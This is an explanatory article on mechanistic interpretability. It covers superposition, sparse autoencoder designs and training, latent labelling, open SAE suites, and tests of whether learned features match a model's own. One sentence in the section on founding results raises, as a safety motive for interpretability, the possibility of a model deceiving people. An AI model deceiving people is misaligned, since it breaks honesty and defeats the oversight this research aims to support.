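# Making language model internals readable: sparse autoencoders, sparse architectures and models' representations of their own states

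## What is inside a language model and why it is hard to read

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each item in its vocabulary is to come next. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. Nobody writes the model's rules by hand, so people can train a working model without knowing how it works. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work back from the weights to a description of the computation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. As with recovered code, a description of a model can be readable and still not match what the model does.

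### From a token to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. They take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up each token in a table to find its embedding, a fixed list of numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps at each token position and that every later step reads from and adds to. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

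The stream then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer makes two additions to it. The first comes from attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head gives every earlier token a weight, applies a linear transformation to the stream at those positions, and adds the weighted average of the results to the stream at the current position. In a story that begins "John hates parties", a head can carry information about "hates" to the later position where the model has to predict John's mood. The second addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the entries in the stream and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. The neuron then adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled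 by the function's output.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the whole layer in one line:

r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

The stream after layer i equals the stream before it, plus the attention output, plus the MLP output. After the last layer, a matrix turns the resulting vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities.

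Anyone who has the weights can print every activation, the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token, but these numbers have no labels. In the residual stream, they do not even have natural axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and have a model that behaves identically. The 517th entry of the vector therefore has no particular meaning. The stream also combines the output of many neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons per dimension have added their output to the same vector.

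### One neuron, several meanings

Neurons seem a better place to start, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which gives the neuron axes a special status. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. A few units in neural networks do have clear meanings. The best-known early example is a single unit in a pre-transformer language model, described in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), that tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units.

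Most neurons are not like that. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small one-layer transformer that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Someone who knows only that this neuron fired knows very little about the input. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they seem to be the norm. A post on the forum LessWrong, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, cites a study in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of them. GPT-4's limitations may explain some of that failure, but probably not all of it.

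Training favours neurons with mixed meanings when a model has fewer neurons than things worth distinguishing, because mixing lowers the loss. Bricken and colleagues give a simple example. Imagine four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by its own next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in A and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69.

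### Features as directions

The more general explanation is superposition. It starts from the idea that a feature, meaning a property of the input or of the model's state, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and not necessarily to any single neuron. An activation x is then roughly a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

Here fⱼ is the direction for feature j, and aⱼ is how strongly that feature is present. Only a few of the aⱼ are nonzero for any one token, since a given piece of text is about few things. Superposition means that n, the number of directions, exceeds the number of dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) ranks four quantities, each far smaller than the next: the numbers of active features, neurons, features, and possible combinations of active features.

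A space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so any extra feature directions must overlap with others. For example, five features can share two dimensions if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Projecting the activation onto a feature's direction gives that feature's reading. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, its reading is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31, and the two far corners read −0.81. These false readings are called interference. A small negative offset followed by a ReLU sets them all to zero, leaving only feature 1's reading. But if features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. A weak feature 2 alone would produce the same activation, so the two cases can't be distinguished, and packing in extra features works only if features rarely occur together.

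Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that networks can learn this trade-off through training alone. They trained small networks to compress 20 artificial features into five dimensions and then reconstruct them, with errors on more important features weighted more heavily. When every feature was usually present, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, the networks began to store additional ones at overlapping angles, starting with the less important. Networks without the ReLU never stored these additional features. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

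Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, report strong superposition in four families of open language models. These models have to fit more than fifty thousand tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions, so the tokens' vectors overlap. The overlaps are small, on the order of one over the square root of the number of dimensions, or about 0.016 for a stream of 4,096. Nobody knows how many features more abstract than tokens a model holds, but theory sets a high upper limit. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that if at most k features are active at once, storing m features so that simple projections can read them takes a number of dimensions that grows only as k² log m. For fixed k, the number of features a model can store therefore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, while doubling k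 takes roughly four times as many dimensions for the same m.

The idea that features are directions remains a hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has counterexamples: some models place the days of the week on a circle, and others place the numbers in an addition problem on a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers. The weak version is so loose that hardly any result could refute it. Whether a search finds a direction also depends on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the board game Othello, where a search for a direction separating black from white stones reached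 only 62–75% accuracy, while a search for one separating "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99%.

### Tools and routes

A probe, one of four tools that recur throughout this literature, is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from activations. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour towards a concept. If the output changes, the direction has an effect, but that effect may never occur when the model runs without the added vector.

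Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero or with its average over many texts. The researcher then looks at what breaks.

A circuit is the set of parts and connections in a model that researchers think carry out a task. To test a circuit, they ablate everything else and check whether the model still performs the task. Then they ablate only the circuit and check whether the model fails.

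Probes and steering vectors are easy to confuse, since both are directions associated with a concept. Garg and colleagues distinguish them using two features, "cat" and "happy". If the direction for cat is (1, 0) and the direction for happy is (0.6, 0.8), the two overlap. The ideal cat probe is then (1, −0.75), which gives 1 for cat and 0 for happy, and the ideal happy probe is (0, 1.25). Adding the cat probe to an activation, as if it were a steering vector, raises the cat reading by 1.56 but also lowers the happy reading by 0.94, so the vector that reads cat perfectly is the wrong one for steering toward it.

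Polysemantic neurons can still form compact circuits, because a neuron with several meanings can do one job cleanly in a test where its other meanings don't come up. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to pass both circuit tests almost perfectly on subject–verb agreement, the choice between "is" and "are" after "The parents".

Researchers have tried three ways to get something more readable than raw activations. One is to leave a trained model as it is and decompose its activations afterwards, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions. Another is to build sparsity in from the start. Bricken and colleagues tried allowing only a few neurons to be active at a time, but abandoned this because the neurons still mixed meanings. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025)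 describes limiting the connections instead, so that each neuron has a few dozen rather than the usual thousands. The third is to look for what a model represents about its own state, such as whether it knows an answer.

### Four claims about one feature

All three routes produce statements of the form "this part of the model represents sentiment", and such a statement can mean several things. In an October 2026 survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, separate four claims:

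- an encoding of the activations recovers their true underlying structure (recoverability);
- a description predicts when a feature fires or what effects it has (semantic interpretability);
- an explanation identifies computation that the original model uses (mechanistic faithfulness);
- a feature helps with some stated task (behavioural utility).

The direction in a model's activations that best predicts a feature may not be the one that most affects the model's output. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found an example in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. In GPT-2 small, a direction from an ordinary probe sorted the most extreme tokens into positive and negative with 89% accuracy, compared with 86% for a direction trained for its causal effect. The ranking reversed when the researchers intervened on the larger Pythia-1.4b. They took pairs of film reviews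 with opposite verdicts and swapped only the part of the activation lying along each direction. Swapping along the probe's direction flipped the model's verdict in 16.8% of cases, compared with 53.5% for the causally trained direction.

Ablation suggests that the model uses the direction even when nobody intervenes. Tigges and colleagues took reviews that Pythia-2.8b had classified perfectly and removed sentiment directions at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than 1%.

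This is good evidence, but a three-number example in the survey shows why it cannot be conclusive. Suppose a positive review produces the activation (2, 0, 1), a negative one produces (0, 0, 0), and the model's verdict is the sum of the second and third numbers. The first number differs between the reviews but doesn't affect the verdict. The second could affect it but is always zero, so only the third makes a difference. A researcher now picks the direction that mixes the first two numbers equally and copies the positive review's value along it into the negative review. The activation becomes (1, 1, 0), and the verdict changes from 0 to 1, but only because the researcher has changed the second number, which never varies in the model's normal operation. Ablation is misleading in the same way, since removing that direction from the positive review leaves (1, −1, 1) and lowers the verdict to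 0. The mistake shows up only when the researcher tests the first two numbers separately and finds that swapping either one alone doesn't change the verdict. Ablation can also miss something the model does use. If a model computes sentiment twice, for example, removing one copy may change nothing.

Recoverability is even harder to establish, because a real language model has no known set of true features to check against. Tigges and colleagues suspect that their sentiment direction would split into more specific kinds of sentiment. They also found a direction for emotionally charged words in general, so a single axis from negative to positive describes the activations as well as two separate directions, one for negative and one for positive.

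How useful a circuit is depends on the task and even on the wording of the prompt. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare published results from researchers who amplified a sentiment circuit in Gemma-2-2B to improve its classification of film reviews. With one prompt, the model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, rose by 37.19 points, from 45.29 to 82.48. With another prompt, the same intervention raised the score by 2.96 points.

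## How a sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features

If an activation is a weighted sum of a few feature directions, then making it readable means finding the directions and the weights, both of which are unknown in a real model. Mathematicians call this problem dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) solves it approximately and uses little enough compute to run on billions of activations.

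### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each row of the matrix W_enc computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and the bias b_enc shifts the result. In the original design, the function f is a ReLU. Each entry of z is one latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

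x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, so x̂ is a constant plus a sum of directions, each weighted by its latent.

To train an SAE, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, record the activations at one point in the network, and adjust the SAE's weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error, and the other is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a penalty weight λ. Most training recipes fix the length of every decoder column at 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve every latent and double the length of every column, which would lower the penalty without making the SAE sparser. Training the SAE does not change the language model.

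A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the L1 penalty. Suppose the dictionary has three directions, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). A at strength 1.2 plus B at strength 1.6 reconstructs the activation exactly, and so does C alone at strength 2. Mixtures of all three also work, since each unit of C replaces 0.6 of A and 0.8 of B. All these solutions have zero reconstruction error, but the L1 is 2.8 for A and B together, falls by 0.4 with each unit of C, and reaches 2 for C alone, so training favours C.

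This preference assumes that the shorter description is correct. Even if the language model had stored A and B together at those strengths, the SAE would still use C.

The encoder has to compute its answer in one step. For C it can use the row (0.6, 0.8), which gives 2 on this activation. The row for A must give zero here, even though the activation has a large component in A's direction, so it must be something like (1, −0.75), which gives 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. Encoder rows and decoder directions can therefore differ, for the same reason that the best probe for a feature differs from the best steering vector. The encoder must also use the same rows for every input, which causes errors. On the activation (1, 0), which is pure A, the row for C gives 0.6 when it should give zero. An algorithm that searched for the best combination of features separately for each activation would avoid such errors.

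Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic search algorithms but chose the SAE's weaker encoder, partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself cannot access. That encoder closely resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at pulling features out of superposition.

### The founding results

SAEs predate today's language models. *Position* (2025), a paper that recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, traces them to 2011 and 2014 work on images, in which the latents detected features such as edges. Two papers from autumn 2023 established the method for language models.

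Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion activations from the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer transformer. They trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents and studied one with 4,096 in detail. One of its latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. Looking at individual neurons would not have revealed it, because the neuron that tracks it most closely fires on a mixture of non-English languages. When they set the latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They also trained a second transformer from a different random start, and its dictionary contained a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic latent.

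To see how much of the layer the dictionary captured, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured the model's loss. The loss rose by 21% of the amount it rises when the MLP is switched off entirely, so the dictionary recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. They warn against reading too much into these percentages, because they expect each further gain to need more and more features. They also found no single metric for whether an SAE was working. A measure of total information looked promising but did not track how interpretable the latents seemed to a person.

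During training, some latents stop firing, and these dead latents waste space in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset them to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

The other founding paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, found that SAE latents scored higher on automated tests of interpretability than directions found by comparable methods. Training the SAEs took orders of magnitude less computing power than training the language models. The paper also states the field's most ambitious hope, to list all of a model's features and so guarantee that it will not behave dangerously, for example by deceiving people.

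In 2024 the method reached commercial models, when Templeton and colleagues applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* and Gao and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) note in *Gemma Scope 2*, citing Templeton's work, that larger dictionaries contained features that smaller ones had missed completely. Gao and colleagues contributed the TopK design and an extra loss term that keeps latents from dying, and later projects adopted both.

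### Shrinkage and the newer designs

The L1 penalty makes z sparse, but it also distorts the values that remain. Suppose that only C is active in the example above, at strength a, and that the penalty weight is 0.4. The loss is then

(2 − a)² + 0.4a

The loss is smallest at a = 1.8, where it equals 0.76, compared with 0.80 at the correct value of 2, so training favors underestimating the feature's strength. The underestimate is half the penalty weight, here 0.2, regardless of how strong the feature is, and a feature with a true strength below 0.2 is set to zero. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) call this systematic underestimation "shrinkage" in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. A smaller penalty weight reduces shrinkage but lets more latents become active.

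Their remedy, the Gated SAE, separates choosing which latents are active from estimating how strong they are, which the ReLU encoder does in one step. A gate computes one number per latent and switches the latent on if the number is positive. A parallel calculation sets the latent's strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so in the example the gate's number can shrink to 1.8 while the reported strength stays at 2. The on/off switch provides no gradient for training, so the gate needs its own training signal. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) sets out the loss, which includes a second reconstruction error computed from the gate's numbers alone. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' tests on language models of up to 7 billion parameters, the Gated SAE needed half as many active latents as the standard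 SAE for comparable reconstruction.

JumpReLU achieves a similar effect more simply, by giving each latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. With a threshold of 0.9, the latent for C would output 0 instead of the false reading of 0.6 for the activation (1, 0), and would still output the full 2 for (1.2, 1.6). An ordinary ReLU could suppress the false reading only with a negative bias, which would lower the true reading by the same amount.

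JumpReLU SAEs also replace the L1 penalty with a penalty on L0, the number of active latents. If the penalty is 0.4 per active latent, C alone adds 0.4 whether its value is 1.8 or 2, so shrinking the value no longer lowers the penalty. But the count does not change when a threshold moves slightly, which again leaves no slope. Training therefore uses an approximate slope, estimated from the values that fall in a narrow band around each threshold.

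TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty. They keep the K largest latents for each token and set the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the sparsity directly. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or a technical term. BatchTopK selects the largest values across a whole batch instead. With K = 50 and four tokens, it keeps the 200 largest, so one token might use 20 latents and another 90. Because this selection depends on which other tokens are in the batch, researchers replace it with fixed thresholds after training, which turns the SAE into a JumpReLU SAE.

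Matryoshka training is mainly meant to reduce absorption, in which a specialised latent fires instead of a general latent in cases the general one should cover. An ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation with its whole dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct it with just the first part of the dictionary, then with a larger part that contains the first, and so on. The early latents have to be broadly useful because some of these reconstructions use only them. McDougall and colleagues found that early latents in their Matryoshka-trained SAEs do fire more often than late ones, though not in strict order.

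No design has been best on every measure. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but that its comparison with JumpReLU on Gemma-2-2B gave mixed results when researchers looked at the language model's predictions. The sparsity setting can matter more than the design, and nobody knows the right K for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features with K = 20 but only 23.4% with K = 50.

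### How latents get their labels

Training produces directions without names. A dictionary may have hundreds of thousands of latents, too many for people to label by hand, so a language model usually does the work. The standard procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model and the SAE over a large body of text and collect the passages on which a given latent is most active.
2. Show these passages to a language model and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
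3. Give the description to a language model along with passages it has not seen, and test whether it can predict where the latent fires.

In the last step of the version that McDougall and colleagues use, the judge receives the description and a shuffled list of passages and has to pick out the ones that activate the latent. Latents that fire rarely tend to score slightly higher than those that fire often. Wider dictionaries and more active latents improved reconstruction but had little effect on the scores.

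A label based on the passages that activate a latent most strongly can be wrong about its weaker activations and about text on which it doesn't fire. In the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied, Arabic script accounts for 98% of the tokens on which the "Arabic script" latent is strongly active, but only 25% of those on which it is barely active. The latent also often fails to fire on the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the"), where a different latent fires instead.

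Researchers can also label a latent by its effect on the output. They multiply the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that produces the model's scores for each word, then read off the words that the latent makes more likely. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows a latent whose top words include "food", "Foods" and "products", and cites evidence that labels of this kind are more useful than input-based ones for controlling what a model writes. Researchers can also use each kind of label to check the other. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude descriptions based on input passages and asked which words each latent would promote. Claude chose correctly 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

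Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a latent's label. Support is weak if the label rests only on selected examples, and moderate if it predicts activity on unseen passages. Support is strong if the label also holds up on passages that resemble the concept without containing it, and distinguishes the latent from similar ones. By this standard, the usual three-step procedure provides moderate support at best.

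Several recent methods try to improve on it. Some set an AI agent to propose a label, test it and revise it. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, dispense with example passages when labelling and train a language model to describe a decoder direction that they insert into its own activations. They give the model a fixed prompt asking for an explanation and, at one layer, change the activation h at several token positions:

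h′ = h + α n v

Here v is the decoder direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the activations at those positions, and α is 0.2, so the added vector is about a fifth as long as a typical activation. The layers above the insertion point then generate a label. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned only those layers, using up to 48,000 latents whose existing labels had passed a quality filter. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE latents.

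They tested the method on held-out latents and used another language model to judge whether each new label agreed with the one on Neuronpedia. Before fine-tuning, Gemma 3 27B's labels agreed for 1.2% to 2.5% of latents, depending on the test set. After fine-tuning on all 48,000 examples, agreement rose to 56.1% for latents drawn from the whole dictionary under a strict quality filter, and 52.3% under a looser one. Among the early latents in the dictionary, which Matryoshka training makes more general, it reached 80.5%. Agreement was much lower for late layers and small models. With 12,000 training examples and the looser filter, it was 48.1% at layer 16 of the 27B model, 24.5% at layer 53, and 3.9% at layer 22 of the 1B model.

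Agreement with existing labels does not show that the system's labels are accurate. Meng and colleagues criticise labels based on example passages as superficial, yet they use such labels to both train and evaluate their system, so it may have learned to reproduce the labels' mistakes. Some disagreements favour the new label. Neuronpedia labels one latent "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and SAEVerbalizer labels it "forever", and the latent's strongest examples all centre on the word "forever". The system can also describe combinations of latents it was not trained on. When the researchers inserted a latent for coffee together with one for love and enthusiasm, it answered "love of coffee".

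### The open dictionaries

Few research groups can afford to train SAEs for a whole model. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. An SAE with 65,536 latents for one of its layers has about 537 million weights, and a set for all 36 layers has about 19 billion, more than twice as many as the model. Much research therefore depends on a few suites that large companies train and describe publicly, three of which cover recent open models.

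| Suite | Language models | Where the SAEs sit | Latents per SAE | Active latents per token | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | Every layer: residual stream, attention output, MLP output | 16k or 262k; up to about 1 million at four depths | 10 to 150 | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Every layer: residual stream only | 32k to 128k | 50 or 100 | TopK |
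| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | Every layer at three sites for 1.7B and 4B; residual stream at layers 0–8 for 8B | 16k or 65k | 80 or 160 | JumpReLU |

Gemma Scope 2, the broadest release, covers both the base version of each Gemma 3 model, which has only learned to continue text, and the chat version. For the chat versions, McDougall and colleagues started from the base model's SAEs and continued training them on conversations in which Gemma had written the replies. They also added a penalty on latents that fire too often, which eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. The release includes transcoders, which imitate what a layer does instead of copying its activations. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs with 262k latents, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time, for most purposes. In the same announcement, the team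 says it has given fundamental SAE research a lower priority but still expects the tools to be useful.

*Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Some of the dictionaries for these models have 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, compared with 16 times for ordinary models. Six of the seven models covered are base versions. According to Alibaba Cloud, the training set was only 0.5 billion tokens, a sixteenth of the number of activations that Bricken and colleagues used for their one-layer transformer. Deng and colleagues report that almost all the SAEs finished training with a negligible number of dead latents.

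In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-Instruct SAE on the chat versions of Qwen3. They used 5 to 9 billion tokens from a public dataset, so other researchers can repeat the training. They also promised to release the code and weights "in the coming months".

Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen3-Instruct SAE measure reconstruction quality in two ways. The first is the share of the variance in the activations that the SAE captures. The second is the delta loss, which is how much worse the language model's predictions get when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. Errors that account for little of the variance can still affect the predictions. He and colleagues found that doubling the number of active latents in the Qwen3 SAEs from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance captured but generally brought the model's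 predictions closer to normal.

Reconstruction quality also varies by layer. In the residual stream and MLP outputs of Qwen3-1.7B, reconstructions preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, much less in layers 2 to 4, and gradually more from there to the last layer. He et al. suggest that features are more thoroughly mixed in layers 2 to 4, but they did not test this.

The two suites differ in which part of a layer is hardest to reconstruct. In Gemma 3, replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction harmed predictions more than doing the same to the attention or MLP output. In Qwen3, replacing the attention output was the most harmful. The teams recorded attention at different points, before the layer's final attention matrix in Gemma and after it in Qwen, which may explain some of the difference. They also used different training text and numbers of active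 latents.

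## Whether the features found are the model's own

Training pushes an SAE toward the shortest description of an activation, whether or not the language model uses the same directions. Since nobody has a list of a real model's true features, researchers test for a match indirectly. They build artificial activations from features they chose, randomize parts of the SAE or the language model, or train the same SAE many times and check which latents recur.

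### Artificial data with a known answer

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from 3,200 true features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a weighted sum of about 20 features. The researchers trained four SAE designs on this data, each with the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct target for active latents (20). For each true feature, they then found the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity to it. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

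When all the features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. Yet these three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which would normally seem reasonable.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about three per million. TopK now recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, while explained variance was about 71%. The recovered features were almost all common ones. The reconstructions stayed almost as accurate because common features make up most of the activity. Calculated from these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE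 can therefore miss most of the features and lose little accuracy, which makes it harder to list everything a model represents.

TopK's success when features are equally frequent is an obvious objection to any claim that SAEs can't find true features. Korznikov and colleagues regard this success as an artefact of a simple set-up, because TopK showed no comparable advantage on a real model. But their real-model tests don't measure recovery of true features, so they can't settle whether it is an artefact. TopK also did better in their own tests on *SynthSAEBench*, an artificial benchmark whose features are correlated and form hierarchies. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.32 for BatchTopK.

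Other artificial tests also provide some evidence in favor of SAEs. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) ran a slower dictionary-learning algorithm from two starting points. Its initial score for agreement with the true features was 0.87 when it started from a TopK SAE's dictionary and 0.30 when it started from a random one. Both runs ended at the same result, but the random start needed about 50 rounds to reach a level that the SAE start reached in five. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Anthropic's model Claude redesigned an SAE for SynthSAEBench and raised its F1 score, which measures whether latents fire when the matching features are present, from 0.88 to 0.97. That equals the score of probes trained with the correct answers. The post's author suspects that much of the gain comes from tuning to one artificial model.

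### Splitting and absorption

The features in Korznikov and colleagues' own data occur independently, whereas real features often depend on each other. For example, a text about dogs is always about animals. This dependence lets an SAE lower its loss by learning the wrong directions.

One result is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. Suppose that text about dogs produces the activation (1, 0.5), text about cats produces (1, −0.5), and other text produces (0, 0). A dictionary with one latent does best with the direction (1, 0), a "pet" latent that fires on both animals and leaves a squared error of 0.25 each time. A larger dictionary can give dogs and cats a latent each. The error then falls to zero, only one latent is active at a time, and the "pet" latent disappears. Whether the model appears to have a feature for pets therefore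 depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, cite work by Leask and colleagues that found that latents change with dictionary size in practice.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the model stores "animal" along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1), so that a horse gives (1, 0) and a dog gives (1, 1). A faithful dictionary represents the dog with two active latents. An SAE can instead keep (1, 0) for other animals and point its second latent along (0.71, 0.71), which reproduces the dog's activation by itself at strength 1.41. This cuts the L1 penalty term from 2 to 1.41 with no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The encoder row for the "animal" latent becomes (1, −1), which gives 1 for a horse and 0 for a dog.

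Suppose a latent fires on text about animals but never on dogs. Its strongest examples would all be about animals, and the label "animals" would probably score well, but ablating the latent to remove the concept of animals would leave the concept of dogs in place. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script latent, which often fails to fire on the prefix "al-", may be a real example.

More training data does not reliably help. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations often scored better on a test for absorption than those trained on 500 million.

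### SAEs with random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues asked how far an SAE's scores depend on the directions it has learned. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, along with three handicapped versions:

- The Frozen Decoder keeps its random starting directions, and only the encoder learns when to use them.
- The Frozen Encoder keeps random encoder rows, which largely fix what each latent responds to. It learns the thresholds and the decoder.
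- The Soft-Frozen Decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They compared these with ordinary SAEs on reconstruction, on automatic labelling and on two further tests. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best separates, for example, biographies of different professions, and measures how accurately it classifies them; guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing replaces some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents:

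| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues report average scores of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on editing. They conclude that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. That is generous, because the probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder and the editing score from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and neither baseline achieves both. Across three model layers and two SAE designs, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Still, the gap in probing scores would be much wider if a good score were proof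 of learned features.

The baselines are also not fully random. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that their biases, thresholds and any matrix that is not frozen still learn from real activations. The Frozen Decoder's encoder can therefore learn to detect a concept, and probing measures only detection. For the results in the table, the Frozen Decoder's starting directions also follow the overall spread of real activations, because Korznikov and colleagues used the random initialization that worked best for each baseline.

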